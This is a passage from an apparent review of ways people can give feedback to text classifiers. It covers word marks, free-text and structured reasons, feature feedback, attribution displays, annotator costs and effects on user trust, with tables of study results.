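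Marks on words can't express combinations of words, and a separate experiment with BERT-base measured how much advice about pairs adds to advice about single words. With HatEval as the starting point, advice about single words raised F1 from 0.295 to 0.368, and adding advice about pairs raised it to 0.399. With Stormfront, the figures were 0.421, 0.446 and 0.457. Single words thus supplied about 70% of the gain in both cases, and the extra gain from pairs was small compared with the variation between training runs. Adding pairs also made the models more biased in their treatment of identity groups than advice about single words alone.

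The reasons were also slow to produce. Writing one took 25 seconds for hate speech and 14 for sentiment, after the annotator had labelled the text and inspected the scores. Annotators found a pattern worth describing in only about 15% of the hate-speech texts, so each finished reason took about 2 minutes 20 seconds of work. In the sentiment task they found one in 62% of texts, and each finished reason took about 31 seconds. The annotators were three computer science graduate students, and two of them checked each reason that the third wrote. The reported totals probably leave out this checking, because they are close to the time for labelling, inspecting and writing alone.

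### Writing reasons in free text

Hancock and colleagues let annotators explain a label in an ordinary sentence, without first showing them a model's explanation. The tasks were to decide whether a sentence describes two people as spouses, says a chemical causes a disease, or reports that one protein acts on another. For example, an annotator might label a sentence as true because "her husband" is within three words of the second person's name.

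A simple parser converts each sentence into several possible labelling rules, most of them wrong. The program discards any rule that gives the wrong label to the example it came from, gives every text the same label, or duplicates another rule. The remaining rules vote on the labels for thousands of unlabelled texts, and rules that often disagree with the others count for less. A classifier then learns from the resulting labels.

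Thirty explanations took as long to collect as 60 labels but produced much better classifiers, with an average F1 of 0.466 against 0.302. The size of the advantage varied by task.

| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | Labels needed for a similar F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouses | 0.501 | 0.159 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Chemicals and diseases | 0.423 | 0.326 | just over 1,000 |
| Proteins | 0.473 | 0.421 | about 150 |

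Only 8% of the sentences in the spouse task described a married couple, so labeling 60 random sentences would yield about five positive examples. One rule based on the phrase "her husband" can find many more. In the protein task, where 22% of the examples were positive, explanations cut the time needed by a factor of about 2.5. The disease result is little evidence about annotators, because its explanations came from a person translating existing code into English. With enough labels, ordinary training did better than training on explanations, whose rules made mistakes.

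The classifier didn't need to learn the stated reasons exactly. Replacing the parser with a perfect one raised average F1 only from 0.466 to 0.468, and the classifier also picked up useful phrases that no annotator had mentioned. Free text is therefore a good way to get labels with little effort, but it is less useful for removing shortcuts, since the classifier can still learn any cue that goes with those labels. Rules taken from free text also miss many of the texts they should match because people can express the same thing in many ways, as Wang, Qin and colleagues (2019) note in *Learning to Annotate*.

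Language models can now learn from a written reason without a parser. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) trained models on Chinese tasks such as topic classification, using labels with written reasons. Their smallest model averaged 73.4 when it learned from labels alone and 68.1 when it learned to write the label followed by the reason. A reason contains far more tokens than a label, so it dominated the training. When the researchers calculated the errors on labels and reasons separately and then added them, the average rose to 77.0.

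Reasons can therefore help or harm a model, depending on how it learns from them. But because a commercial language model wrote these reasons after seeing the correct labels, the experiment doesn't show how much people's own reasons would add. It also doesn't show whether written reasons can correct a known fault in a classifier.

### Naming what separates two examples

Saying how two texts differ may be easier than explaining a label in full. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) builds a learning method on such comparisons. The program classifies a new example and justifies its answer with an earlier example of the class it chose. If the answer is wrong, a teacher gives the right class and names a feature that only one of the two examples has.

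In their illustration, the program classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish and lives in water. This feature separates seahorses from horses, though it doesn't identify fish in general, since some mammals also live in water. For film reviews, a feature could be "contains 'not' directly before 'good'", so this kind of answer can express word order, negation and absence.

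The program keeps a list of rules, each with a class and some conditions. When a rule gives a wrong answer, the program adds a condition based on the teacher's feature. If no rule fits, the program gives a default answer and starts a new rule if that answer is wrong.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove a limit on how many mistakes the program can make. They assume that the examples fall into m groups, that all members of a group have the same label, and that a single feature separates any two groups with different labels. The program never creates more than one rule per group, and no rule needs more than m conditions because each new condition excludes at least one whole group. Every mistake adds a condition, so the program makes at most m² mistakes, or 100 for ten groups. This limit doesn't depend on the number of possible features, which matters for text because the number of possible phrases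 is practically unlimited.

In a small test on 101 animals, the program made 14 mistakes before it classified them all correctly, but the teacher was simulated by a computer. Real teachers make errors, and *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) extended the guarantees to allow for them. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) lowered the limit to m(m − 1) + mk mistakes, where m is the number of groups and k is the number of answers that break the assumptions. With ten groups and five such answers, the limit is 140. The improved program deletes any rule that reaches m conditions, because a rule can become that long only after a bad answer.

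In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) drop the assumption about groups and allow any set of teachers. A teacher is a way of labelling examples plus a way of choosing which feature to name. For each set, they define a number d, which equals the lowest limit on mistakes that a program that makes no random choices can guarantee if the teacher is always right.

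Comparisons can greatly reduce the limit on a program's mistakes. Suppose the label depends on whether a text contains one particular word from an infinite vocabulary. No program can guarantee any limit on its mistakes if it learns from labels alone. With feature feedback, the program can keep predicting that the word is absent, using an empty text as its justification. When the teacher first corrects it, the teacher names the word, and the program makes no further mistakes.

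However, wrong answers can lead to many more mistakes. Bar Oz and colleagues restart the program whenever it makes more than d mistakes, which guarantees at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes if k answers are wrong. With d = 10, five wrong answers raise the limit from 10 to 65. They also show that no method can do much better for every set of teachers. If a teacher makes errors at a steady rate, the program's additional mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of texts. Learning from labels alone avoids this growth whenever it has a finite limit on mistakes to begin with.

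These guarantees cover the number of mistakes, not the time it takes to think of a good feature. One reviewer of the 2018 NIPS paper worried that the method shifts the whole effort of building the classifier to the user. For someone worried about shortcuts, this is partly an advantage, because every condition in the program's rules comes from a feature that the teacher named, so "posting" could become a condition only if the teacher chose it.

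### Choosing a form

None of these studies compares all the forms of feedback on one task, so the table below describes what each form offers without ranking them.

| Form | What it can express | Effort | Expertise | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word marks and scores | Whether or how much one word counts | About 3 s per mark | Knowledge of the subject | Models with word weights; networks through an explanation loss |
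| Learned features | Whether a whole pattern is useful | One word cloud per feature | Little, with clear instructions about bias | Small convolutional networks |
| Replacement rules | Which rewordings should not change the label | About 16 s per rule | Fluent reading; tested on people with technical training | Any model the developer can retrain, for short texts |
| Structured reasons | Order, distance and combinations of words | 31 to 141 s per reason, including the search for faults | Ability to read attributions and write for a parser | Networks with attributions |
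| Free-text reasons | The same, plus absence and counts | About twice as long as a label | Knowledge of the subject | Any model that can learn from imperfect labels |
| Separating features | Any difference the teacher can name | One answer per mistake; no timings | Ability to find features that hold beyond two examples | Programs that learn lists of rules |

Asking for word marks first is still sensible, because they take little effort and advice about single words brought most of the gain in the experiment by Yao and colleagues. A developer can then read a sample of the remaining mistakes and check whether changing the importance of any one word would fix them. If the same phrase or word order keeps causing mistakes, a structured reason can describe it. If rewording a text without changing its meaning changes the prediction, replacement rules can correct this directly. When positive examples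 are rare and unlabelled texts are plentiful, a few dozen free-text reasons may help more than thousands of labels.

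## What to show people and how to ask

A developer who asks people to mark words has to decide which explanation to show them, which texts it will come from and what feedback they can give on it. These choices limit what the marks can fix, because people mostly comment on what they are shown.

### One prediction or the whole model

An explanation can cover a single prediction or the whole model. Of the 15 debugging studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed, ten explained only single predictions, two explained only the whole model and three did both.

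People shown a single prediction can read the text and see how each word is used. But a correction that suits one text may harm others, and a series of such corrections can leave the classifier worse overall. A word list for the whole model isn't tied to one text, but it takes words out of context and can be very long. The email program in *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned* (Kulesza, Wong and colleagues, 2009) showed users every word it used, about 16,000, though *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) gives the number as about 6,000 for the same study. Users could sort the list, but finding a particular word was cumbersome, and changing many of the words made little or no difference to the predictions.

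A neural network has no such list, so the developer has to build one, for instance by averaging each word's scores over many texts, as XMD does. Averaging can hide a fault, because a word such as "not", which pushes some texts towards one label and some towards the other, may have an average score near zero.

One compromise is to explain a group of similar predictions together, such as every harmless comment that the classifier flagged as abusive. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no debugging study that had tried this, and they recommend trying it.

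### Where the word scores come from

In a classifier like EluciDebug's, the scores on the screen come directly from the model's parameters. For a neural network, they are estimates, and different methods can give different scores for the same prediction. Suppose a network gives the review "not bad" an 80% chance of being favourable, "not" alone 40%, "bad" alone 10% and an empty text 50%.

The simplest method deletes one word at a time. Without "not", the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.10, so "not" scores 0.70. Without "bad", it falls to 0.40, so "bad" scores 0.40.

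LIME also deletes words in combination. For this review, the weighted sum that it fits is:

estimated probability = a + u × (1 if "not" is present, otherwise 0) + v × (1 if "bad" is present, otherwise 0)

It chooses a, u and v to minimize the squared errors. If all four versions of the text count equally, u (the score for "not") is 0.30 and v (the score for "bad") is 0. v is 0 because it averages two opposite effects: "bad" raises the probability by 0.40 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.40 when "not" is absent. But LIME gives more weight to versions closer to the original text. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for versions missing no words, one word and two words, the scores become 0.43 for "not" and 0.13 for "bad".

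A word's Shapley value is the effect of adding that word, averaged over every order in which the words could be added. The popular method SHAP is based on Shapley values.

| Method | Score for "not" | Score for "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| LIME, all versions equal | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| LIME, closer versions count more | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Shapley values | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Every row describes the same network correctly, but a display that hid scores below 0.20 would show "bad" only with the first method. With longer texts, LIME's scores can also change from one run to the next. A text of 30 words has more than a billion possible versions, so LIME tries a random sample of them.

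Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers representing each word. They are usually much faster than running the classifier on many altered texts, but they require access to the model's parameters. They can also understate the importance of decisive words, because when a network is almost certain of its answer, slightly changing any word's numbers has hardly any effect. A variant called integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging this sensitivity over a series of steps from a blank input to the real text.

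### What a cut-off hides

Most displays show only the words with the largest scores. In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) highlighted up to five words at a time to explain how a program had filed emails. One participant complained that "points" was the only keyword in an explanation, although the program had used every word in the message. The fault was in the display, but a system that treated every complaint as a correction would have changed the model.

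Showing only the top few words can make an explanation seem to contradict the prediction. For example, if five words in a message each add 0.5 to the total for hockey and 30 others each subtract 0.1, the total is −0.5. The program therefore predicts baseball, but a top-five list contains only hockey words.

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), Bhavya Ghai and colleagues asked people to teach a program to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000. The program drew a bar for each detail about that person, such as age and occupation. One participant protested that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000", but the program also added a base chance to these details, and that pointed the other way.

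People seldom suggest details that a display leaves out. Only one participant in that experiment did, and Ghai and colleagues advise against shortening the list further. A tool for adding words helps, as the heavy use of EluciDebug's suggests, but only with words that should count. If a shortcut such as "Posting" has the sixth-largest score and the list shows only five words, people won't see it to strike it out.

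Explanations can also be too long. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which showing people all of a model's internals made them worse at spotting its flaws, probably because there was too much to take in. They suggest showing more detail only when someone asks for it. A short list of words with a button to show more would do this, and it could also state how much of the total score the visible words account for.

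### Shortcuts nobody suspects

People can miss a shortcut even when it is on the screen, but explanations do widen what they think about. In the income experiment, participants who saw predictions without explanations commented mostly on the person's job. Those who also saw explanations commented on a wider range of details, often ones that surprised them, such as marital status, race and gender.

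This is encouraging, but those details are easy to recognise as questionable. The researchers also didn't plant a known fault, so the experiment can't show how many faults people missed. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude from other studies that users have sometimes noticed from explanations that a model was faulty, but that this is harder when the flaw isn't obvious. Word marks are therefore better evidence against the words people strike out than for the words they leave.

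Explanations can also persuade people that a wrong prediction is right. Compared with seeing predictions alone, seeing explanations helped participants who had done well in practice trials to label more accurately, but made those who had done badly more likely to agree with the program's mistakes. Each group had only 12 people, and the second effect was barely significant. Even so, it takes little effort to follow Ghai and colleagues' suggestion and let people make their own judgement before they see the explanation.

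To catch shortcuts that look reasonable, a developer needs a check that doesn't depend on someone finding them surprising. Ravuru and Srivastava's rewriting test is one such check, because it can be applied to any cue that correlates with a label in the training data.

### Which texts to show

Someone has to read every text shown with an explanation, so the choice of texts matters. Two of the studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's review explained only the classifier's mistakes, though both simulated the feedback instead of asking people. Showing real people only the mistakes should be an efficient way to repair visible failures, because they know something went wrong.

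However, a shortcut that works on the available texts produces few mistakes. Since 99% of the newsgroup posts containing "Posting" were about atheism, a classifier relying on the word would usually have been right about them. A developer looking for shortcuts therefore has to show people correct predictions as well as mistakes.

Another strategy is to show people the cases the classifier is least certain about. This is common when collecting labels, and Ghai and colleagues used it in the income experiment. Each participant labelled 20 cases for a classifier at an early stage of training and 20 for one at a later stage. The early labels raised the classifier's accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points, depending on the group, but the later ones made almost no difference. Participants' own accuracy fell from 62–67% at the early stage to 54–59% at the later one, when guessing would give about 50%.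 By the later stage, the cases the classifier was least certain about were also hard for people. Income is hard to guess from census data, so the decline may be smaller for a task such as sorting emails by topic.

The paper that introduced LIME offers a third strategy, which is to choose texts whose explanations together cover many important words. The program first gives each word an importance based on its scores across all the texts. It then picks texts one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most importance not yet covered. Suppose the importances are 4 for "Posting", 3 for "Host", 2 for "God" and 1 for "Bible", and there are three texts to choose from:

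| Text | Words in its explanation | Importance at first | Importance added after choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Posting", "Host" | 7 | none |
| B | "Posting", "God" | 6 | 2 |
| C | "God", "Bible" | 3 | 3 |

The program picks A and then C, because B would mostly show "Posting" again. This strategy suits a search for shortcuts, since it doesn't depend on whether the predictions are right. But it relies on the attributions, so a word they miss won't affect the choice.

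People need to be asked more directly about the reasons behind correct predictions. Ghai and colleagues found signs that people are less inclined to accept a prediction but fault its reasons than to reject a prediction but approve of its reasons. It would help to ask "Is the label right?" and "Are these good reasons for it?" separately. Participants in the income experiment rated the program's reasons higher when its predictions were correct, so a quick rating provides some information. But asking for marks only where ratings are low would miss shortcuts that happen to give the right answer.

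### What people volunteer

To find out what corrections people want to make, Stumpf and colleagues gave 13 students without a computer science background printed emails and pens instead of a working program. The students saw which of four folders a program had chosen for each email and why. They could write anything on the page and said what they were thinking as they worked. They made 331 criticisms and suggestions. Participants in the income experiment could also comment freely, and 142 of their 258 comments contained usable feedback.

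| Suggestion | Emails (331) | Income (142) |
|---|---|---|
| Use different words or details | 53% | 20% |
| Change how much something counts | 12% | 65% |
| Consider combinations or relationships | 9% | 7% |
| Read or split the text differently | 10% | none |
| Other | 16% | 8% |

Requests to reverse a detail's effect count toward the first row in the income column but the second row in the email column. Even so, the two groups clearly favoured different corrections.

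Part of the difference probably comes from the subject matter. Many words in an email have nothing to do with its folder, so people can remove them, while age and occupation both help predict income. The format of the explanation also matters. In the email study, a list of keywords for and against a folder prompted 69% of the suggestions about how much words should count, and an explanation based on a similar email prompted 63% of the suggestions about combining words. A developer therefore shouldn't treat people's suggestions as a neutral measure of what they know.

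People give other kinds of feedback on other tasks. In *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010), nine students corrected labels such as "Seeking Information" on short segments of a transcript. They talked about combinations of words more often than single words. They mentioned relationships between words or segments 44 times, and 34 times they chose a label because none of the others fitted. They gave a word's presence as a reason about three times as often as its absence.

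The absence of a word and negative evidence are also hard to explain. In the email study, nobody said anything good about the list of words that counted against the chosen folder, and several people didn't understand it. With two classes, a developer can avoid the problem by colouring each word by the class it supports, as EluciDebug does. With more classes, it may be clearer to compare the predicted class with one alternative at a time.

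### Where people get stuck

In the 2009 study with the full word list, 11 pairs of students tried to correct the email program. They could drag a bar for each word between "Required" and "Forbidden" for a folder, and the program immediately recalculated its predictions. Kulesza and colleagues recorded the pairs' conversations for 40 minutes and noted each time a pair got stuck. This happened an average of 29 times per pair, though each pair filed only about 16 messages.

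| What they were stuck on | Share |
|---|---|
| Which word or message to change | 41% |
| How changes affected the rest of the system | 29% |
| How, where or whether to give feedback | 14% |
| How to set a word's bar | 13% |
| What the program's response meant | 3% |

People had much more trouble choosing a word than setting its score, and they got stuck as often at the end as at the beginning. Kulesza and colleagues later found that 42% of the pairs' questions were requests for specific advice, such as which words to change, by how much, and what would happen next.

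A program can answer some of these questions by suggesting words that would make a difference. In the earlier example, the odds were 2 to 1 that Bob's message was about hockey. Removing a word could move the message to the baseball folder only if that word favoured hockey by more than 2 to 1, as "Bob" did. The 2009 paper proposes hiding words if adjusting them would not significantly affect a prediction. That would shorten the list for someone correcting a single message, though a hidden word might still matter in other messages.

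The 2010 transcript study tested other kinds of help on 74 people. Every version of the program explained its predictions, accepted suggested words and phrases, and marked the predictions that had changed. One version added details of the program's reasoning, showing the words whose absence mattered and the number of segments each suggestion could affect. Another added details of its output, showing a pie chart of its confidence in each possible label and comparing the mix of labels the user had given with the mix it was predicting. A third added both sets of details.

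Only the version with the output details led to a significant improvement. People's suggestions raised F1 by 18% on average compared with using their labels alone, but individual results ranged from a 33% fall to a 204% rise. With the other versions, many suggestions did more harm than good. Kulesza and colleagues think the version that showed everything may have had too many displays.

The output details also influenced people in ways the researchers hadn't intended. Some followed the pie chart when they were unsure, and one said, "I felt like I HAD to agree with the program." Another tried to use the labels equally often after seeing how common each one was. As with explanations, it would be safer to show the program's confidence only after people have given their own label.

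### Marks or scores

Participants in the income experiment wrote comments and never had to set a score, though Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite it as evidence that lay people are bad at correcting scores. Ghai and colleagues say only that an exact correction "may be challenging" for a lay person. They observed that people described changes loosely, as in "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". Some commented on the same detail in one case after another, apparently adjusting it towards a range they had in mind.

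A developer could match this way of thinking by offering a few choices, such as "should count less", "about right" and "should count more". A slider makes sense when the program can show the effect immediately, so people can try a value and adjust it. Otherwise, the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 on someone's slider probably doesn't mean anything. For a suspected shortcut, a yes-or-no mark is usually enough, because the word shouldn't count at all.

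A yes-or-no question can still ask for either irrelevant or relevant words. Asking for irrelevant words directs people's attention to the classifier's faults, while asking for relevant ones can add knowledge it lacks, especially when it has few labels. But people also name relevant words that the classifier has already learned. In the email study, for example, they suggested "enron" for a folder called Enron News.

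Stumpf and colleagues tested the email suggestions on 371 other messages from two of the folders. When the program had to follow the suggestions strictly, it was about 5 percentage points less accurate than with labels alone, in part because many suggestions were redundant. Using the same feedback more loosely beat labels alone for 11 of the 13 participants. How much relevant words help therefore depends heavily on how the developer uses them.

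People leave some words unmarked when answering either question. Participants in the income experiment usually commented on just one detail, typically the one that least matched their expectations. If someone strikes out one word from a list of ten, the developer shouldn't assume they approved the other nine. Requiring an answer for every word removes the doubt but takes longer. Raghavan and colleagues measured 2.8 seconds per word, so ten words would take 28 seconds, about twice as long as labelling a document. A quicker compromise is to require answers only for the few words with the largest scores and record the rest as unjudged.

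### How people misread heat maps

Many explanations appear as heat maps, in which a stronger colour behind a word means a higher score. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read these colours correctly. Fifty crowd workers each saw 150 sentences from online reviews, with a random strength of colour behind every word. They rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colour was the only information they had about the model, so nothing else should have affected their ratings.

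People gave shorter words lower ratings, perhaps because a short word has a smaller patch of colour. They gave higher ratings when the sentence was short or the sentiment was strong. Ratings also varied with capital letters, a word's grammatical role and how far the person had got through the experiment. Bar charts removed the effect of word length, and adjusting the colours to allow for people's errors reduced the drift in ratings over the session.

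The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of this with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. In an experiment with random colours, a word seemed more important when the word to its left had a stronger colour and belonged to the same phrase. For example, a strong colour on "New" could make "York" look more important than its own colour indicated. An unrelated neighbour with a stronger colour made a word seem less important by contrast. In a second experiment, with real SHAP scores, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead, so a developer can't correct for them with one simple rule.

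Jacovi and colleagues confirmed the effect of word length. When the colours were random, they found no significant effect of a word's position in the sentence, which Schuff and colleagues had listed among the factors that can matter. In that experiment, the word's own colour had by far the strongest influence, with a test statistic of 581, compared with 16 for word length and at most 1.5 for any effect of neighbouring words. People therefore read heat maps roughly correctly, and their errors matter most when two words have similar scores.

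Neither experiment asked people to mark words, but the same errors could easily affect which words they strike out. A shortcut such as "Re" might look less important than it is because the word is so short, and a harmless word might look suspicious because of the word before it. For marking, a list of words with a bar for each score is safer than a heat map, as long as the text stays next to it so people can see how the writer used each word.

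## Who should do the marking

To mark words well, a person has to know the subject well enough to say what puts a text in its class. Knowing where the texts came from also helps, for example in recognising "Posting" as part of a message header. Few people know both, and the cost of their time varies greatly.

| Source of marks | Knows | Costs | Tends to get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Everyday language and common topics | About $15 an hour | Specialist texts; problems the question doesn't mention |
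| End users | What the labels mean in their own work | Their own time | How accurate the classifier is and whether it is improving |
| Specialists | The subject | Up to $500 an hour | Hard cases, on which they disagree |
| Developers | How the texts were collected and how the model works | Staff time | Subjects outside their own field |
| Language models | Something about most subjects | A fraction of what people cost | Local meanings; marking too many words |

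### What lay people can judge

Most research on word feedback uses tasks that almost anyone can do. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) asked paid online crowd workers whether emails were about hockey or baseball. In the first of two experiments, 91% of the answers were right, 8% were "not sure" and 1% were wrong. People who can label texts this reliably can probably also say which words showed them the topic.

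Medical records can be slow and expensive for experts to label. In *CancerGUIDE* (2025), 13 oncologists read 121 patient notes, averaging nearly 55,000 characters, and chose the treatment that cancer guidelines recommend. Each note took 46.5 minutes on average, which at $500 an hour comes to about $390. When two oncologists read the same note, they chose the same treatment just 64% of the time, though only 11 notes had two readers.

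The oncologists weren't marking words, but their hourly rate gives an idea of what specialist marks might cost. The table below combines that rate with the $15 an hour that crowd workers earned in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), a study of persuasion, and the times that Raghavan, Settles and Zaidan measured. The table assumes that specialists work as fast as the students in the timing studies, which is optimistic.

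| Task | Time | Crowd worker | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one displayed word | 3 s | $0.01 | $0.42 |
| Highlight a rationale in a labelled film review | 59 to 154 s | $0.25 to $0.64 | $8 to $21 |

In the time one patient note takes, an oncologist could judge about 930 words from a model-wide list. The list is therefore a better use of a specialist's time, unless the specialist is reading the texts anyway, as the cancer registry staff were in the study by Metzner and colleagues.

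Hiring experts to mark fake reviews may not help, because people are generally bad at spotting them. The writer of a fake review tries to make it look genuine, so there may be no professional who can point to the telltale words. Labels for such a task have to come from a record of who wrote each text, and a developer should collect more of these labels before asking anyone to mark words.

The necessary knowledge can also be cultural. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a study of hate speech in several languages, describes a Hindi comment in which a human annotator marked the word for "dogs" and expressions meaning "to feel offended" and "to bark". The language models marked only the word for "dogs". An English-speaking crowd worker using a dictionary might do no better.

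Lay people can still do part of a specialist's marking. For example, they can see without medical training that a hospital's fax number is no reason for a diagnosis. But they shouldn't strike out terms they don't understand, so the form needs a "don't know" option.

End users have knowledge that outsiders lack. A crowd worker, for example, would probably strike out the colleague's name that was the right cue for one of Alice's email folders. Honeycutt and colleagues point out that people who use a classifier every day may also be the first to notice when it starts to fail because the incoming texts have changed.

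Developers are best placed to follow up a suspicious word. They can count how often it occurs in each class and find out how it got into the texts. They can also look for faults that the marking question doesn't cover. Crowd workers in the FIND experiments left the gender bias in place because the question was about abuse.

### How well crowd workers choose words

Smith-Renner and colleagues tested whether crowd workers' words improve a classifier more than their labels do. Each of their two experiments had 180 participants, though they excluded two from the first. The classifier was from the same family as EluciDebug's. In the first experiment it had learned from 16 emails and was 76.5% accurate, and in the second it had learned from 200 and was 94.4% accurate.

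All participants reviewed the same 20 emails with the classifier's predictions. The weak classifier got five wrong and the strong one got two. Half the participants saw the three words that most influenced each prediction. A third of the participants gave the classifier no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected its labels, and a third chose three words per email that should count and said which sport they indicated.

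The classifiers didn't change during the sessions. Afterwards, the researchers applied each person's feedback separately, adding the 20 labelled emails to the training set or adjusting the weights of the chosen words by 20%.

| Average accuracy | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| After 20 labels | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| After about 60 words | 86.2% | 95.8% |

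Words did better than labels, by 2.6 points for the weak classifier and 0.7 for the strong one. But the word group did more work per email, because they had to read it and decide on its topic, as the label group did, and then pick three words. Smith-Renner and colleagues don't report how long each group took. If choosing the words doubled the time per email, the fair comparison would be with 40 labels. The word group also in effect labelled each email by naming a sport for the words, but the researchers didn't use those labels. A developer could train on both the words and the labels.

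Accuracy also varied more from person to person with word feedback than with labels. For the weak classifier, the standard deviation between people was 2.7 points after word feedback and 1.4 after labels.

Seeing the explanation made almost no difference, changing the improvement from either kind of feedback by less than 0.2 points. With the weak classifier, 76.9% of the words people chose were not among its top three for that email, and people who saw those three words chose them only slightly more often than people who didn't (28% against 21%). With the strong classifier, whose words were better, those rates were 52% and 40%.

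So people can name useful words without seeing an explanation first, at least for a familiar topic. The experiment doesn't show whether they need an explanation to find shortcuts. People were asked only for words that should count, and the test emails came from the same collection as the training emails. The researchers had also deleted the senders' addresses to stop the classifier from learning them, and an explanation is most useful for exposing that kind of cue.

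### What marking does to trust

Unlike crowd workers, who leave when the job is done, end users have to decide whether to rely on the classifier they have corrected. Smith-Renner and colleagues therefore also asked participants for their opinions, on seven-point scales. The table lists the statistically significant effects.

| | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | Explanations raised it; both kinds of feedback lowered it | None |
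| Trust | Explanations lowered it; both kinds of feedback raised it | Choosing words without an explanation lowered it |
| Perceived accuracy | Choosing words lowered it | None |
| Expected improvement | Choosing words raised it | Choosing words raised it |

Explanations helped participants see how bad the weak classifier was. When participants gave reasons for their frustration ratings, 81% of those who had seen explanations said the classifier wasn't good enough, compared with 26% of those who hadn't. This is useful to a developer, because someone who is frustrated by an explanation has noticed a fault.

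Explanations raised frustration whether or not people could give feedback, with no significant difference between the groups. Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected explanations to frustrate people mainly when they could do nothing about the faults they saw. The researchers' advice to offer explanations and feedback together is still reasonable, because feedback offset some of the frustration. There is a second reason to follow it with the strong classifier, which people trusted less when they had to choose words without seeing the classifier's own words.

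Participants in every group said it was important to be able to give feedback, with average ratings of 6.4 and 6.3 out of 7. These ratings don't show how many would keep giving it unpaid.

Participants expected more improvement than the classifier was capable of. In the first experiment, 76% of those who chose words expected it to improve, as did 59% of those who gave labels and 47% of those who gave no feedback. Only 13% of the no-feedback group correctly reasoned that it wouldn't improve because it had nothing to learn from. Another participant in that group said that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms".

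Other experiments suggest that giving feedback can reduce trust. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people photographs with boxes that a program had supposedly drawn around faces. Some participants only said whether the boxes were right. Others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and believed that the program was learning from this. The people who corrected boxes trusted the program less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy rose from round to round.

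In their 2026 paper, Honeycutt and colleagues tried to separate the effect of correcting the program from the effect of believing that it was learning. They combined some of the 2020 data with new participants, 107 people in all, and kept the program's accuracy at 80%. Telling people that the program was learning made no significant difference. Correcting boxes had no significant effect on trust, and its effect on estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance. People who corrected boxes did have a more negative view of how the program had changed over the session. The significant result on trust is the one from 2020, although the 2026 paper's abstract says that correcting boxes lowered trust.

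Two further experiments used a text classifier that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks and listed the five words that most influenced each decision. The participants were 144 crowd workers in one experiment and 94 computer science students in the other. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected labels and rated the words, and others also edited the list of words. The type of feedback had no significant effect on participants' trust in the classifier or their estimates of its accuracy.

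The classifier was 80% accurate in every round, but students in all the groups thought it was improving, including those who had no reason to believe it was learning. The researchers had planted a fault by making "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" count as evidence for history, yet the students rated the classifier's words as more relevant in the last round than in the first.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that subjectivity is the reason. A face is either in the box or not, so correcting boxes means repairing obvious mistakes, which people then remember. Which five words matter most is partly a matter of opinion, so people editing the list feel more as if they are teaching the program their own judgment.

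This is plausible, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish it:

- Only the text classifier gave reasons for its predictions, as Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge. Five sensible words might make a wrong prediction easier to forgive.
- The text task had obvious mistakes too. A passage about a war is not about computer science, and people who corrected such labels didn't trust the classifier significantly less.
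- People redrew boxes only when the program was wrong, whereas they could edit the words for correct predictions as well. The box task therefore tied all the extra work to mistakes. It also contained twice as many of them, 18 in 90 photographs compared with 9 in 45 passages.

The evidence for a contrast between the two tasks is also weaker than the paper implies. A significant effect in one experiment and no significant effect in the other doesn't show that the tasks differ, and the 2026 image experiment found no significant loss of trust either.

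Smith-Renner and colleagues' results suggest that subjectivity isn't the whole explanation. Their participants made the same sort of subjective choice about words, yet this lowered the weak classifier's perceived accuracy and, when there was no explanation, lowered trust in the strong one. The drop in trust fits the idea that the effect depends on whether people see an explanation of the classifier's decisions. A better test would keep the texts and the classifier the same and vary only whether the marks have a single right answer and whether people see an explanation.

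Whatever the cause, people's impressions in these experiments were a poor guide to accuracy. A developer who asks end users for marks should tell them when the classifier has changed and show them its measured accuracy before and after, rather than take their impression that it has improved as evidence that the correction worked.

### Marks from language models

A developer can also ask a language model to highlight the words that justify a label. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on three highlighting tasks: finding errors in automatically written reports, errors in translations, and propaganda techniques in news articles. The models' highlights agreed only moderately with people's, but the models made mistakes at about the same rate as skilled crowd workers and cost far less per text.

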